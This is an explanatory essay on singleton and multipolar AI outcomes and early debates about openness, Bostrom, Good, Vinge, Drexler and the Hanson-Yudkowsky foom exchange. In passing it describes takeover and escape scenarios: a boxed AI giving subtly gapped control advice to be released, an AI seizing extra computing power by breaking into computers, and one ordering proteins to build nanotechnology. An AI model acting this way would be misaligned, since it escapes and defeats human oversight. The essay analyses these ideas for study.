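# Singleton and Multipolar Outcomes: The Theory Behind the Early Debate on Open AI

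## What singleton and multipolar mean, and why they matter for openness

OpenAI launched on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit AI research company. Its founders held that advanced AI would be safer in many hands than in one, and OpenAI (2015) wanted AI to extend individual human wills and be distributed as broadly and evenly as possible. Co-chair Sam Altman expected many AIs to stop the occasional bad actor, but thought nothing could counteract a single dominant AI that went wrong or came under a villain's control. The blogger Scott Alexander (2015) quoted at length from the interview where Altman made this argument in *Should AI Be Open?*

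The terms for testing that claim come mostly from Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, who had begun writing about single and divided world orders more than a decade earlier.

### Singleton

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) borrowed the word from set theory, where a singleton is a set with exactly one member, and used it for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can exert effective control over the main features of its domain, including taxation and the division of territory. States, firms and families may still make their own decisions under it, as long as no other agency has equal or higher authority. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within its reach.

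A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent AI (one far beyond the best human minds) strong enough that no other entity could threaten it or thwart its plans. Life for citizens would be very different under each, but all three could solve global coordination problems, in which everyone would be better off if all held back but nobody can safely hold back alone. In an arms race, for example, two states spend heavily on weapons that neither wants, because each fears the other. An authority over both could forbid the weapons and enforce the ban. Bostrom gave the ability to solve such problems as one of several reasons for wanting a singleton of a good type.

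The term "singleton" describes how the world's decision-making is structured, not who rules or how well. Bostrom wrote that singletons could be "good, bad, or neutral". He also thought that a singleton might contain an enormous variety of people pursuing their own ends, as a liberal democracy does, and that a dominant AI might only enforce a few background rules while the inhabitants hardly noticed it. He even counted as a singleton a moral code that spreads everywhere because its followers favour one another. That stretches the meaning of "agency" a long way, but the dispute over AI concerns the plainer cases, where a government, a group or a machine holds the top position.

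The number of AIs in a world does not determine whether it is a singleton. For example, a world republic in which every citizen owns a capable AI would have billions of AIs, but it would still be a singleton because it has one highest authority.

### Multipolar outcome

In a multipolar outcome, several independent powers, human or AI, remain after advanced AI arrives, and none can control the rest. For example, the United States, China and three or four companies might run AIs of about equal capability, with each able to do the others serious harm but not to dictate terms to them.

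*Multipolar Scenarios*, a glossary entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate took place, defines the term more loosely, as a scenario in which no single AI or agent takes over the world. This definition differs from Bostrom's when powers agree to merge. If those same states and companies signed a treaty and set up an enforcement body that none of them could defy, the result would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, even though nobody had taken over the world.

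Altman's argument requires a balance of power, in which no AI or coalition of AIs can overpower the others. A multipolar outcome doesn't guarantee this. In a multipolar world with ten AIs, the two strongest could each be too weak to rule alone but able to rule together, which would leave the other eight unsafe. A multipolar outcome also may not last, since half a dozen equal powers in one decade may give way to a single power in the next.

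### Takeoff, lead and decisive strategic advantage

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human level. *Superintelligence 6*, a study guide to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, discusses how fast a human-level machine might become superintelligent. Bostrom's categories ranged from a fast takeoff, lasting minutes or days, to a slow one, lasting decades or centuries.

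Alexander illustrated the fast case with dates. On 1 January, a laboratory has a toy AI about as smart as a cow, able to identify certain objects in pictures and navigate a complex environment. By 1 February, the AI has solved one of the great open problems of mathematics and started to build a ring around the sun. The example starts well below human level, so the takeoff itself would take only part of that month. In the slow case, AI gradually passes through the human range, people have time to adjust each version, and many AIs of about equal ability exist at any time.

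The speed of a takeoff doesn't determine how widely the gains are spread. In a local takeoff, one project makes most of the gains. For example, a single laboratory's AI might rewrite its own software all spring and by summer outperform the rest of the world's researchers, whose systems have hardly improved. In a distributed takeoff, a dozen firms might improve together by copying or buying each other's discoveries, with none getting far ahead. A takeoff that lasted only weeks could still be distributed if every laboratory had the same code and similar machines, and one that lasted twenty years could still be local if a single government controlled the supply of the necessary chips.

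A project's lead is how much time it is ahead of the second project. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a commentary on a forecast of the near future, considers a scenario in which America is on track to get superintelligence three months before China. Calendar time is a convenient measure because nobody has a good scale for general ability, but how much a lead matters depends on how long the takeoff lasts, since three months means little in a takeoff of thirty years and a great deal in one of thirty days.

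"Decisive strategic advantage" is Bostrom's term for superiority, technological or other, that is sufficient for complete world domination. The usual example is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons after 1945, though people who know the idea well disagree about whether it qualifies. KatjaGrace (2014) ran a discussion of the question in *Superintelligence 7*, for a reading group on Bostrom's book. JoshuaFox suggested that the United States could have dominated the world had it used its few bombs on Soviet cities and built more before the Soviet Union recovered. Lumifer answered that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing a very large part of its territory, its army and most of its manufacturing to the Germans in 1941 and 1942. Lumifer also argued that it had a good air force, and that losing a few cities might only have prompted it to overrun the rest of Europe. KatjaGrace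 added that the United States was itself a large fraction of the world, and that a small group would have found it hard to gain power the same way.

This can't be tested, but the exchange shows how much the advantage depends on the rival as well as the weapon. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the same point in general terms and notes that dominating a rival may be much harder than threatening to destroy it. The holder must also act on its advantage. The United States did not, and its nuclear monopoly ended with the first Soviet test in 1949. Bostrom's 2005 note describes the alternative, in which an agency with a decisive lead uses its superiority to stop others from catching up, especially in technologies essential to its security. A lead in AI would turn into a singleton in this way.

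### Capture by a small group is not the same as a singleton

People who worry about one AI ruling the world tend to merge two fears. One is that a small group, such as a company or a clique, will decide the future for everybody, and the other is of any single top-level authority, whoever runs it. Bostrom separated the two in his 2017 article *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. He pointed out that a singleton is equally compatible with many people shaping the future together and with narrow interests seizing it. One could therefore oppose capture by a small group and still want a singleton.

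Someone who worries that the directors of some company will own the first superintelligence may want power spread among many people. She may also worry about a possibility Bostrom raised in the same article, that engineering a devastating microorganism may one day be cheap while protection against it remains prohibitively expensive. That worry may lead her to want an authority that can police every laboratory on Earth, because one accident or one fanatic among a thousand independent actors would be enough to release the microorganism. A democratic world republic would spread power among many people and could also police the laboratories.

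Conversely, a multipolar world can leave power with very few people. If five autocrats each commanded an AI of equal strength, there would be no singleton, but those five people would decide the world's future.

Bostrom thought that openness (by which he meant publishing AI code, algorithms and findings promptly) would probably make both capture and a singleton less likely, since more projects would stay close to the front. Someone worried only about concentrated power would welcome both effects, but the woman in the example would welcome one and regret the other. Elon Musk, OpenAI's other co-chair, reasoned in 2015 that if everyone has AI powers, no small set of individuals can have an AI superpower. His argument is about capture and leaves open whether a world full of AI powers would also need a common authority.

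### The control problem and the political problem

Bostrom's article also separates two problems that any project to build very advanced AI would face. The control problem is how to design an AI that does what its designers intend. The political problem is how to get the individuals or institutions that hold such an AI to use it for the common good.

Suppose a health minister tells an AI to shorten hospital queues. The AI might lock the hospital doors so that nobody can join a queue, which would leave the minister with a control problem. Or it might do exactly what he intended, but if he intended to reserve the beds for members of his party, the country would have a political problem.

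Solving either problem does not solve the other. Alexander joked that people should cry tears of joy if a villain used superintelligent AI, since it would mean that somebody had managed to control it at all. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a more recent paper from the research organisation Forethought, addresses the other side of the distinction. It argues against the view that everything depends on aligning AI with human intentions, after which people could use the AI to solve all their remaining problems.

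The 2015 claim mainly addressed the political problem of who would have AI. It assumed that whoever has an AI can direct it, which is why Alexander complained that OpenAI had skipped the control problem. He was largely right, although Altman did mention an AI that "goes off the rails". In that case, the claim was that the other AIs would contain the faulty one. This works only if most of the others do what their owners intend. Bostrom observed that AIs built from the same template might all contain the same flaw, and then having more of them would not protect anyone.

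The two problems can also conflict, because a short lead over rivals helps prevent a monopoly but leaves less time to finish the safety work. Bostrom imagined a method of control that takes six more months of work once the rest of the AI is complete. A project nine months ahead could do that work and still be first, but a project two months ahead would have to skip it or let a less careful rival overtake it.

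### The second project has to arrive in time

The claim that many AIs are safer than one relies on a balance of power, which is possible only if a second project arrives before the first becomes unstoppable.

If one project reaches human-level AI on 1 January and another on 1 April, the effect of that gap depends on how long takeoff lasts. If it lasts ten years, the second project is only slightly behind and has time to copy its rival, hire, buy hardware or find allies, so a balance of power can form. If it lasts a month, the first project has had superintelligence for two months by the time the second reaches human level. Whether the second ever gets to run its system then depends on what the first project, or its AI, did in February and March.

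People disagree about how easily a project could become unstoppable. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who took part in KatjaGrace's discussion, considered a team with a budget of a billion dollars. If its productivity were multiplied by 10,000, it would still have only a modest fraction of the world's output, and if multiplied by 1,000, it would be smaller than the world's militaries. Another participant, diegocaleiro, objected that a project need not outproduce the whole economy, since matching the armies of the northern hemisphere might be more than enough, and that it could steal what it did not make. Christiano replied that AI looked better suited to production than to war, so states would more probably confiscate a dominant firm's assets than lose their own to it. He thought the most realistic path was an abrupt change in which resources matter. If the capacity to do AI research suddenly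 went from a small part of the world's wealth to most of it, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could find itself with 90%. He thought this was not very likely, and dangerous only if the change was both fast and unexpected.

Openness shortens the leading project's lead, because when everyone has the same algorithms and code, projects differ mainly in computing power and data. It has much less effect on how long the first project needs to become unstoppable. If that takes decades, rivals will probably catch up in time whether or not anyone publishes. If it takes days, a well-equipped project could become unstoppable while others are still installing the same code. Openness can secure a balance of power only if the time the first project needs is shorter than its lead would be under secrecy but longer than its lead would be under openness.

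## 1965 to 2006: From the first ultraintelligent machine to the case for a singleton

The idea that one AI might arrive first and shape everything after it is about fifty years older than OpenAI. Early writers mostly asked what a machine far cleverer than people would do to the world, and gave less thought to what would happen if there were several.

### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good was a British statistician who had broken German codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) begins with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. In the passage that made the paper famous, reprinted in flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964*, Good argued that designing machines is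 itself an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine would do it better than any engineer and could design a machine better than itself. He called the result an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

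This proviso assumes that people would not know how to control the machine and would have to ask it. But if the machine would rather be free, it can give engineers instructions with a gap too subtle for them to notice, so they can trust its answer only if it is already on their side. Good had seen the danger earlier, writing in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that the explosion might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled it, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

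Good also had to explain why anyone would build such a machine. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had said there was no point in making a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker who wrote a book about AI, quotes Good's reply in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. Good thought it fairly probable that an ultraintelligent machine could be built for double the cost of a machine with ordinary human abilities. This was a guess, but his argument relies heavily on it, because it makes the step from human-level machines to far more intelligent ones a short one.

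Good used "first" to mark the point at which human inventors can stop. In his opening paragraph he contrasted the first machine, which people would have to design, with later ones, which would all be designed by ultraintelligent machines. His argument does not involve a race. If the builders of the first machine published the design and a dozen countries had copies within a year, his conclusions would all still hold, since the machines would go on designing better machines and people would fall behind. One machine would dominate only if it improved faster than others could copy it. Good did not claim this in the passage, nor did he say how fast the machines would improve. In a 1962 essay, he explained that by "explosive" he meant far faster than had ever occurred before in any science.

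Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, thought there should sooner or later be only one ultraintelligent machine, under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. He imagined that America and Russia would build the first two, which would meet at a summit conference, perhaps by satellite, and presumably decide to connect themselves into one. He saw this as a possible route to world government. The passage is partly a joke (it ends "Oracles of the world unite!"), and Good did not explain why either government would let its machine merge with the enemy's. Still, it is an early picture of a singleton formed by agreement between equals, without a decisive lead.

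Good became more pessimistic with age. In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) suggested starting an association to deal with the dangers of ultraintelligent machines. In 1998 he wrote a short biography of himself for an award ceremony. Nobody read it out there, but Barrat later obtained a copy. In it, Good suspected that "survival" in the first sentence of his 1965 paper should have been "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and did not suggest that one nation would win.

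### Competition and the leading force

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, had already taken a similar view of competition in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He expected greater-than-human intelligence to appear between 2005 and 2030. He thought progress would continue even if every government feared it, because advances in automation bring such large economic and military advantages that a ban merely ensures that somebody else gets them first. He also argued that rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would make it less able, so competition would favour the more dangerous models. If this is right, adding rivals makes each of them less careful. Vinge did not assume a single winner, however, since he thought superhuman intelligence might also come from computer networks or from close links between people and computers.

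If nobody can prevent a breakthrough, people can still try to influence who makes it. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer who popularised nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule), had taken up that question in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He expected tiny machines that could make almost anything, including copies of themselves. He used the term "leading force" for whoever is ahead when such a technology arrives, and argued that this should be a responsible coalition. If responsible countries gave up the research, they would leave the lead to others.

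The argument that being first matters so much rests on self-copying. A country that invents a better tank still has to build factories, and its rivals have years to respond. But if one ton of self-copying machinery could double every day, there would be more than a million tons after twenty days, and a rival three weeks behind would have almost nothing with which to face them. This makes Drexler's technology a better candidate for a decisive strategic advantage than the atomic bomb was in 1945, when each new weapon took scarce material and a great deal of labour.

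A leading force has to stay responsible after it no longer needs anyone's consent, and the more completely it succeeds, the fewer people can hold it to its promises. It also has to control its own technology. Drexler thought people could use superhuman AI safely by confining it or building rules into it. Vinge disagreed, and asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. In one of the masters' days, the prisoner would have more than 2,700 years to think of helpful-sounding advice that would get the prisoner released.

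### One AI as a guardian

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who had co-founded the Singularity Institute, was more interested in what goals the first powerful AI should have than in which coalition should lead. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, described how to design a benevolent, or "Friendly", AI. According to the Alignment Forum entry *Creating Friendly AI*, he planned for an extremely powerful AI emerging from a very rapid takeoff, which he considered both the most likely case and the prudent one to prepare for.

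Such an AI would soon have no equals, and most people would expect that much power to corrupt it. Yudkowsky answered that humans evolved a tendency to abuse power, and that minds in general need not have it. Among our ancestors, those who seized power for themselves often left more descendants. An AI has no such ancestry, and its designers could leave out what he called an observer-centred goal system, in which an agent's goals revolve around itself.

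He described one possible result as the Sysop scenario, after the system operator of a computer network. A superintelligence would act as the operating system for all matter within human reach. On an ordinary computer, the operating system stops one program from overwriting another's files and otherwise lets programs do what they like. In the Sysop scenario, a man could do as he pleased with his own body and property, but if he tried to stab his neighbour, the knife would not cut. Everyone would have the same basic protection without needing a police force or army.

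Yudkowsky's reply about corruption does not address mistakes. An AI with no desire for power might still have a faulty idea of harm. It might, for example, mistake surgeons for knife attackers and prevent operations everywhere. If different AIs governed different places, patients could at least travel to a place governed by another one.

Three years later, Yudkowsky (2004) revised his account of a Friendly AI's goals in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He proposed that the AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, and then act where those wishes agree. Part of his aim was to give people no reason to fight over who programs the AI, since any group that honestly used this method should get the same result. But it would calm a race only if rivals believed that the programmers had really used the method, and a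 government watching a secret laboratory abroad would have little reason to believe that.

Bostrom shared the starting point, warning in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that a superintelligence might become unstoppably powerful because of its intellect and the technologies it could develop, and that its designers must therefore give it human-friendly motivations. He also made a case for a singleton that would apply even if no AI ever pulled ahead of the others.

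### Competition may select against what people value

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, questioned the belief that evolution will keep producing good things because it has already produced conscious, reasoning creatures. He pointed out that life may have died out early on almost every planet where it began. Observers could exist only on the planets where it survived, so they would see an unbroken record of success even if survival was rare. He added that even if past progress was not luck, it might not continue.

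He described two ways it could go wrong. Both involve uploading, which means scanning a brain in detail and running it as software. In the first, uploads find they can hire specialised software for arithmetic, for language and eventually for making their decisions. Those who insist on doing these things themselves gradually lose out to more efficient competitors. Eventually there may be no whole minds left, only modules trading with one another in an enormously rich economy with nobody conscious to enjoy it. In the second, the workers remain conscious but spend all their time on dull, repetitive work, because anyone who stops to joke, dance or play falls behind.

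People already do many useless things that evolution has not removed. Jokes and dancing, for example, may survive because they show off health and ability, as a peacock's tail does. Bostrom gave several reasons not to rely on this to preserve play. Copied minds would not need to attract mates. An auditor might inspect a mind directly instead of judging it by such displays, much as a bank checks a customer's accounts and ignores his expensive watch. Some forms of showing off are also worthless or harmful, such as the bravado that leads to gang violence. Bostrom argued only that play might disappear, to make people less confident that things would turn out well by default.

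Bostrom considered preventing such competitors from arising at all, but thought it hopeless, since some people alive today would gladly copy themselves and give up leisure to get ahead. He thought it better to change the conditions of competition, for example by taxing outsourcing and subsidising minds that keep their ability to enjoy life. A single country could pass such laws, and his argument for a singleton starts from this point.

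Suppose two countries start equal. One taxes outsourcing and its economy grows by 3% a year, while the other does not and grows by 4%. After a century, the second economy is about 2.6 times as large, and after five centuries about 125 times. The first country has controlled evolution within its borders, but selection now operates between countries and favours the one without the tax. With uploads, which might double their numbers in days, this could happen very quickly. The first country might even foresee this and abandon its humane policy early. Bostrom concluded that only a singleton could control evolution, because it has no competitor to fall behind.

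This assumes that being smaller is eventually ruinous, but a small country could be safe behind a strong deterrent or under laws that everyone obeys. Bostrom allowed that the minds we care about might survive indefinitely with a shrinking share of the world's wealth. He still called that outcome a disaster, because their competitors would use up the space, sunlight and matter that could have supported worthwhile lives. Someone who only wants humane societies to continue somewhere could accept such a world, and would have much less need of a singleton.

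### Problems that many powers may be unable to solve

In his note on singletons, published in 2006, Bostrom placed the evolutionary danger among several problems that a world with many top-level powers might be unable to solve. The others included arms races and a race to colonise space. The economist Robin Hanson had developed a model in which competing colonists burn up the resources of the cosmos to get ahead. Bostrom (1998) had already used this example on a mailing list to explain that he thought of a singleton in terms of global efficiency rather than a single mind.

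Bostrom also listed extreme inequality. A state, an elite group or even an individual might be first to get superintelligence and use it to harm everyone else or seize enormous resources. He acknowledged that the winner might then form a singleton, but thought that one set up beforehand could share the benefits more equally. Unlike Drexler's approach, this does not depend on the winner of the race being responsible, because the common authority would exist before anyone had won.

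The claim that these problems need a singleton is partly true by definition, since Bostrom counted even a stable alliance of leading powers as one. The argument therefore supports binding agreements among states as much as a ruling AI. States have also solved some global problems without any authority above them, as when they phased out most ozone-destroying chemicals under the Montreal Protocol of 1987. But substitutes for those chemicals were available, and no country could have dominated the others by cheating. An agreement not to build superintelligence would be much harder to keep, since a single successful cheat might gain power over all the others.

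Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. He cited the long growth of human organisation from bands of hunter-gatherers to nation states and international institutions. He thought better surveillance might help a singleton form, while cryptography might hinder it. The trend is uneven, since empires have also broken up into independent states, which is largely why the United Nations has grown from 51 members at its founding to 193 now.

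### When a singleton goes bad

Bostrom admitted that the main danger of a singleton is that it could turn bad. States can turn bad too, but other states limit the damage. They may overtake a badly run country, invade it, take in its emigrants or inspire its reformers. East Germany lost millions of people to the West before it built the Berlin Wall, and those who remained could watch West German television. In 1990 the country joined its richer neighbour. If East Germany had been the whole world, its people would have had nowhere to flee to and no other country to copy.

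He also thought that some singletons would add layers of bureaucracy, that trying to create one by force against powerful opponents could be very dangerous, and that trying to prevent one could be dangerous too.

One objection is that such a tyranny might never end. Bostrom thought that surveillance and mind control could make a singleton perpetually stable, and he listed a permanent, global oppressive regime among the risks of creating one. The risk is hard to avoid because his evolutionary argument depends on a lasting singleton. If rebels could easily overthrow it, competition would resume.

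Bostrom answered that a singleton need not be a dictatorship, and that a good one might deliberately keep a variety of societies within it so that a mistake in one would not spread to all. Such variety would not protect people living under a bad singleton, whose rulers would have no reason to allow it. Bostrom also did not recommend setting up a singleton straight away. He wrote that even if only a singleton could prevent the worst outcome, which policies made sense at the time was a separate question.

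## 2008 to 2013: Hanson and Yudkowsky on how fast an AI could improve itself

Bostrom's evolutionary case for a singleton would hold even if AIs improved slowly and side by side. Yudkowsky's guardian AI, however, would have to become too strong for any rival within a short time. In late 2008 he defended that possibility against Robin Hanson on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for.

Hanson taught economics at George Mason University. He had trained in physics and philosophy and spent nine years as a computer researcher, but in this debate he relied mainly on what economists had learned about growth. Yudkowsky had a practical interest in the question because his institute was seeking funds in 2006 to create a self-improving AI, according to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the debate. They argued again in person in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson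 and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts, a transcript and a new technical report.

Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and that few events in history would compare with it. Hanson thought they disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put that chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%. For this to happen, the AI would have to improve very fast and keep its gains to itself. Hanson objected more to the second condition, but the two also reasoned about speed in quite different ways.

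### An AI that redesigns itself

Yudkowsky expected that at some point AI would "go FOOM", by which he meant a local increase in capability that took weeks or hours rather than years or decades. The AI would end up far smarter than anything else around and could quickly produce technology that would take people decades to develop. His example was molecular nanotechnology. The AI might order custom proteins over the internet from a laboratory that delivers in 72 hours and use them to build its first tiny machines.

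Hanson doubted this, objecting that taking over the world might need more than a few mail-order proteins. Yudkowsky replied that ribosomes, the parts of living cells that make proteins, are already fairly general molecular factories and can copy themselves. Hanson answered that the story assumed extreme intelligence, because a week-old AI that had done nothing in the world except place that order would have to know how to set up a manufacturing industry more powerful than everyone else's combined. Ribosomes make the step physically conceivable, but the AI would still need to get its designs right with very few experiments, and each 72-hour delivery would take up a good part of a takeoff measured in weeks.

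Yudkowsky's argument for such speed starts from how progress has worked so far. A discovery often makes the next one easier, as calculus did for physics. Farming fed more people and allowed some of them to specialize. But the human brain hardly changed. A chemist today has much the same brain as the first farmers, with better books and better habits of reasoning. Yudkowsky called the brain a "protected" level because human inventions improve almost everything except the brain itself.

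Suppose a programmer asks a capable AI to write a chess program. Writing it doesn't make the AI any smarter. Then the programmer asks for a better way to store and retrieve memories. If the AI finds one, and its own memory uses the old method, it can install the new one in itself and start on the next problem with a better memory. In Yudkowsky's view, this closes a loop that has been open throughout human history, because what the AI makes becomes part of the AI.

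Yudkowsky used a bond to illustrate the difference a feedback loop makes. If a $100 bond pays $10 a year and the owner spends the interest, she has received $500 after fifty years. Her total receipts are y = mt, where m is the yearly payment and t is time. If she instead buys more bonds with the interest on the same terms, growth depends on how much she already has, so dy/dt = my, and after fifty years she owns about $11,700 worth. He did not think anyone could describe a self-improving AI by solving such equations. He used them to explain why he would not extend past trends into a future with an extra feedback loop.

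Human societies already use their improvements to make further ones. Better computers help engineers design better computers, and Hanson asked why only changes to mental architecture should count as "recursive". He had brought up Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who in the 1960s set out to build tools that would help his team build better tools. Yudkowsky answered that the mouse left most of the work to people. He wrote that if each click had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point, there might have been cause for concern. His claim concerns how much of the work of making further improvements each improvement makes easier, and on that measure an AI redesigning its own thinking differs greatly from an engineer with a better mouse. It is harder to establish that the difference is large enough to produce a takeoff within weeks.

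### Why some self-improving systems stop

Some programs could already improve themselves in 2008, but none had led to runaway improvement. Yudkowsky began with the optimizing compiler, which translates a program into machine instructions and makes it run faster. A programmer can run such a compiler on its own code. Suppose this makes the compiler 20% faster, and the extra speed lets it find proportionally more improvements on the next pass. Each round then yields a fifth as much as the previous one, so the total gain rises to 24%, then 24.8%, and never passes 25%.

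Eurisko, a more ambitious program that the AI researcher Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980, was a collection of rules of thumb, including rules for changing the rules. It began with the advice to investigate extreme cases and moved on to cases close to the extremes. It designed a fleet that won a championship in the war game *Traveller*, although it had never played a human before. Even with Lenat stepping in to remove bad rules, it eventually ran out of useful changes to make.

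Yudkowsky thought Eurisko lacked insight, the kind of abstract understanding that solves a whole class of problems at once. Lenat concluded that such programs learned slowely because they knew so little, and spent the following decades on Cyc, a database of common knowledge that his team entered by hand. Hanson found Lenat's explanation plausible. That explanation suggests a slower takeoff, because an AI that mainly needs knowledge would have to read, observe and experiment as well as redesign its memory.

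In Yudkowsky's account, people at first do most of the work of improving an AI, since it is too stupid to improve itself much. At some point it can make improvements large enough to lead to further improvements, and the process takes off. He compared this threshold to the one physicists crossed in Chicago in 1942, when they produced the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction.

### Fermi's pile

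In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky described how Enrico Fermi and his colleagues built a pile of graphite and uranium in a squash court at the University of Chicago. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, and some of those neutrons split other atoms. The reproduction factor, k, is the average number of further splittings that each splitting causes. Fermi calculated that k would reach one between the 56th and 57th layers of the pile.

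On 2 December 1942, with the 57th layer in place, the team pulled out the last control rod a little at a time. At first, the radiation rose after each pull, then levelled off. Stray neutrons kept starting new chains of splittings, but each chain died out. In mid-afternoon Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and announced that this time the radiation would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes until he shut the pile down 28 minutes later. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the American government's official account of the bomb project, gives the observed multiplication factor with all the absorbers removed as about 1.0006.

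Yudkowsky contrasted this with a factor of 0.9994, which is just over 0.1 percent smaller. If 1,000 atoms split in the first round, the two factors give the following numbers.

| Rounds completed | Splittings per round, k = 0.9994 | Splittings per round, k = 1.0006 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 549 | 1,822 |
| 10,000 | 2 or 3 | about 403,000 |

A tiny, smooth change in the cause has turned a process that dies out into one that grows without a built-in limit. For AI, this means Eurisko's failure is weak evidence about its successors. Someone who had watched a hundred systems improve a little and stop could still be badly wrong about the next one, even if it were only slightly better.

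The factor alone does not determine how fast growth is, however. At 1.0006, the number of splittings takes about 1,156 rounds to double. In Fermi's pile that took two minutes, because a round lasted about a tenth of a second on average. If an AI needed a month to design, build and test each round of improvements, the same factor would give a doubling time of 96 years. The AI would be past the threshold but improving far too slowly to count as foom. Foom within weeks would require either very short rounds or a factor far above one.

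The analogy also treats each round as much like the last. The uranium atoms in a pile are all alike, but a programmer cannot make the same improvement to the same line of code twice. Yudkowsky acknowledged this and suggested looking at the AI broadly enough to ask about its average factor. But that average may fall as the AI uses up the easy improvements, or rise as it gets better at finding hard ones. Fermi did not have this problem, because more neutrons did not change the uranium or graphite enough to matter. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, a later retelling, describes what would have happened if the neutrons had changed the pile and the factor had jumped from 1.0006 to 1.02 before anyone could add the emergency cadmium. The radiation would then have doubled every 35 rounds. An AI is more like this imaginary pile, because the AI being improved is also doing the research, but nobody knew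 whether its factor would rise or fall.

Yudkowsky thought that a sudden gain in computing power might also push an AI over the threshold. In *Hard Takeoff*, a post from December 2008, he imagined an AI that would need fifty years to make the improvements it has planned. It gets 10,000 times as much computing power by breaking into poorly defended computers across the internet or renting a great many. He supposed that this might make it improve only ten times as fast. Fifty years would become five, which is still too slow for foom, so the rest of the acceleration would have to come from improvements that lead to further improvements.

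### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson started from the history of human economic growth, in which he saw long periods of steady growth and a few abrupt changes to a much faster rate. The foraging economy, which began when humans appeared about two million years ago, doubled roughly every 250,000 years. The farming economy, which began about 10,000 years ago, doubled about every 900 years, and the industrial economy, which began about 200 years ago, has doubled about every 15. He also counted the appearance of animal brains, some 600 million years ago, as an earlier change of the same kind.

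The farmers' economy grew over 250 times as fast as the foragers', and the industrial economy about 60 times as fast as the farmers'. If another growth mode brought a similar jump, the economy would double every three weeks to three months. Hanson himself estimated a doubling time of a week to a month, and he expected the transition to take a few years at most. Judging by the gaps between past transitions, he thought the world was perhaps already overdue for another one, and would be substantially overdue in a century.

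An economy that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year, which would take 180 years at the industrial rate. Thirty years of growth at the present rate would take two months, or two weeks at the fast end of Hanson's range. His forecast was hardly cautious, and its fastest case overlaps with the slowest cases that Yudkowsky would have called fast.

But his figures describe the whole economy. If a company produces a thousandth of the world's output when the new mode begins, and everybody's output doubles each month, then after a year the company is about 4,000 times as large but still produces a thousandth of the total. Its suppliers, its competitors and the police forces that might restrain it have grown as much as it has. In a foom, the AI would grow while almost everything around it stood still. Very fast general growth would be foom only if one project could grow much faster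 than the rest, which Hanson thought unlikely.

The estimate relies on two jumps between three human growth modes, which are enough to suggest a pattern but too few to test it. Hanson himself gave a chance of between a quarter and a half that the series would not continue roughly as it had. Yudkowsky objected that the forecast did not depend on what the next big invention was. He thought a series of drugs that each added five points to people's IQs might shorten the doubling time to something like seven years, and that a superintelligence that redesigned itself should shorten it far more. A forecast of one month seemed to him much too fast for the drugs and much too slow for the superintelligence. Hanson answered that his single estimate averaged over his uncertainty about which invention would come next. This is a fair defence, but it means the forecast does not show how fast the world would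 change if the next invention were a self-improving AI.

### Trends or causes

Much of the exchange was about how to reason when an event has no close precedent. Yudkowsky agreed that records of similar cases are a better guide than detailed plans when the cases really are alike, as with building projects, where people are habitually too optimistic. Detailed reasoning works for a moon rocket, even on a new kind of flight, because physicists can calculate how each part will behave. He thought a self-improving AI fit neither description. For such cases he recommended what he called the weak inside view, which means working out the causes and drawing only rough conclusions, and only where the argument strongly favours one side.

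One of his examples was the death of Socrates. An onlooker may predict that Socrates will die because other people who drank hemlock died, while a biochemist may predict it because she knows how the poison stops nerves from working the muscles. If Socrates has an unusual body, the biochemist is more likely to notice that the poison may not kill him. But her advantage depends on having the right theory. An Athenian doctor with a mistaken theory of poisons would make better predictions from what happened to others who drank hemlock.

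Hanson made a similar complaint. He argued that all reasoning picks out some features and ignores others, so the choice was not between shallow comparisons and deep causes. We estimate how hard a hammer strikes from its length and the mass of its head, but we judge whether it would look good on a wall from its colour and texture. In his view, the useful features for a system that grows by accumulating knowledge came from research on economic growth, which thousands of researchers had tested against cases for decades. Yudkowsky was using concepts he had worked out himself, which few others had adopted or tested.

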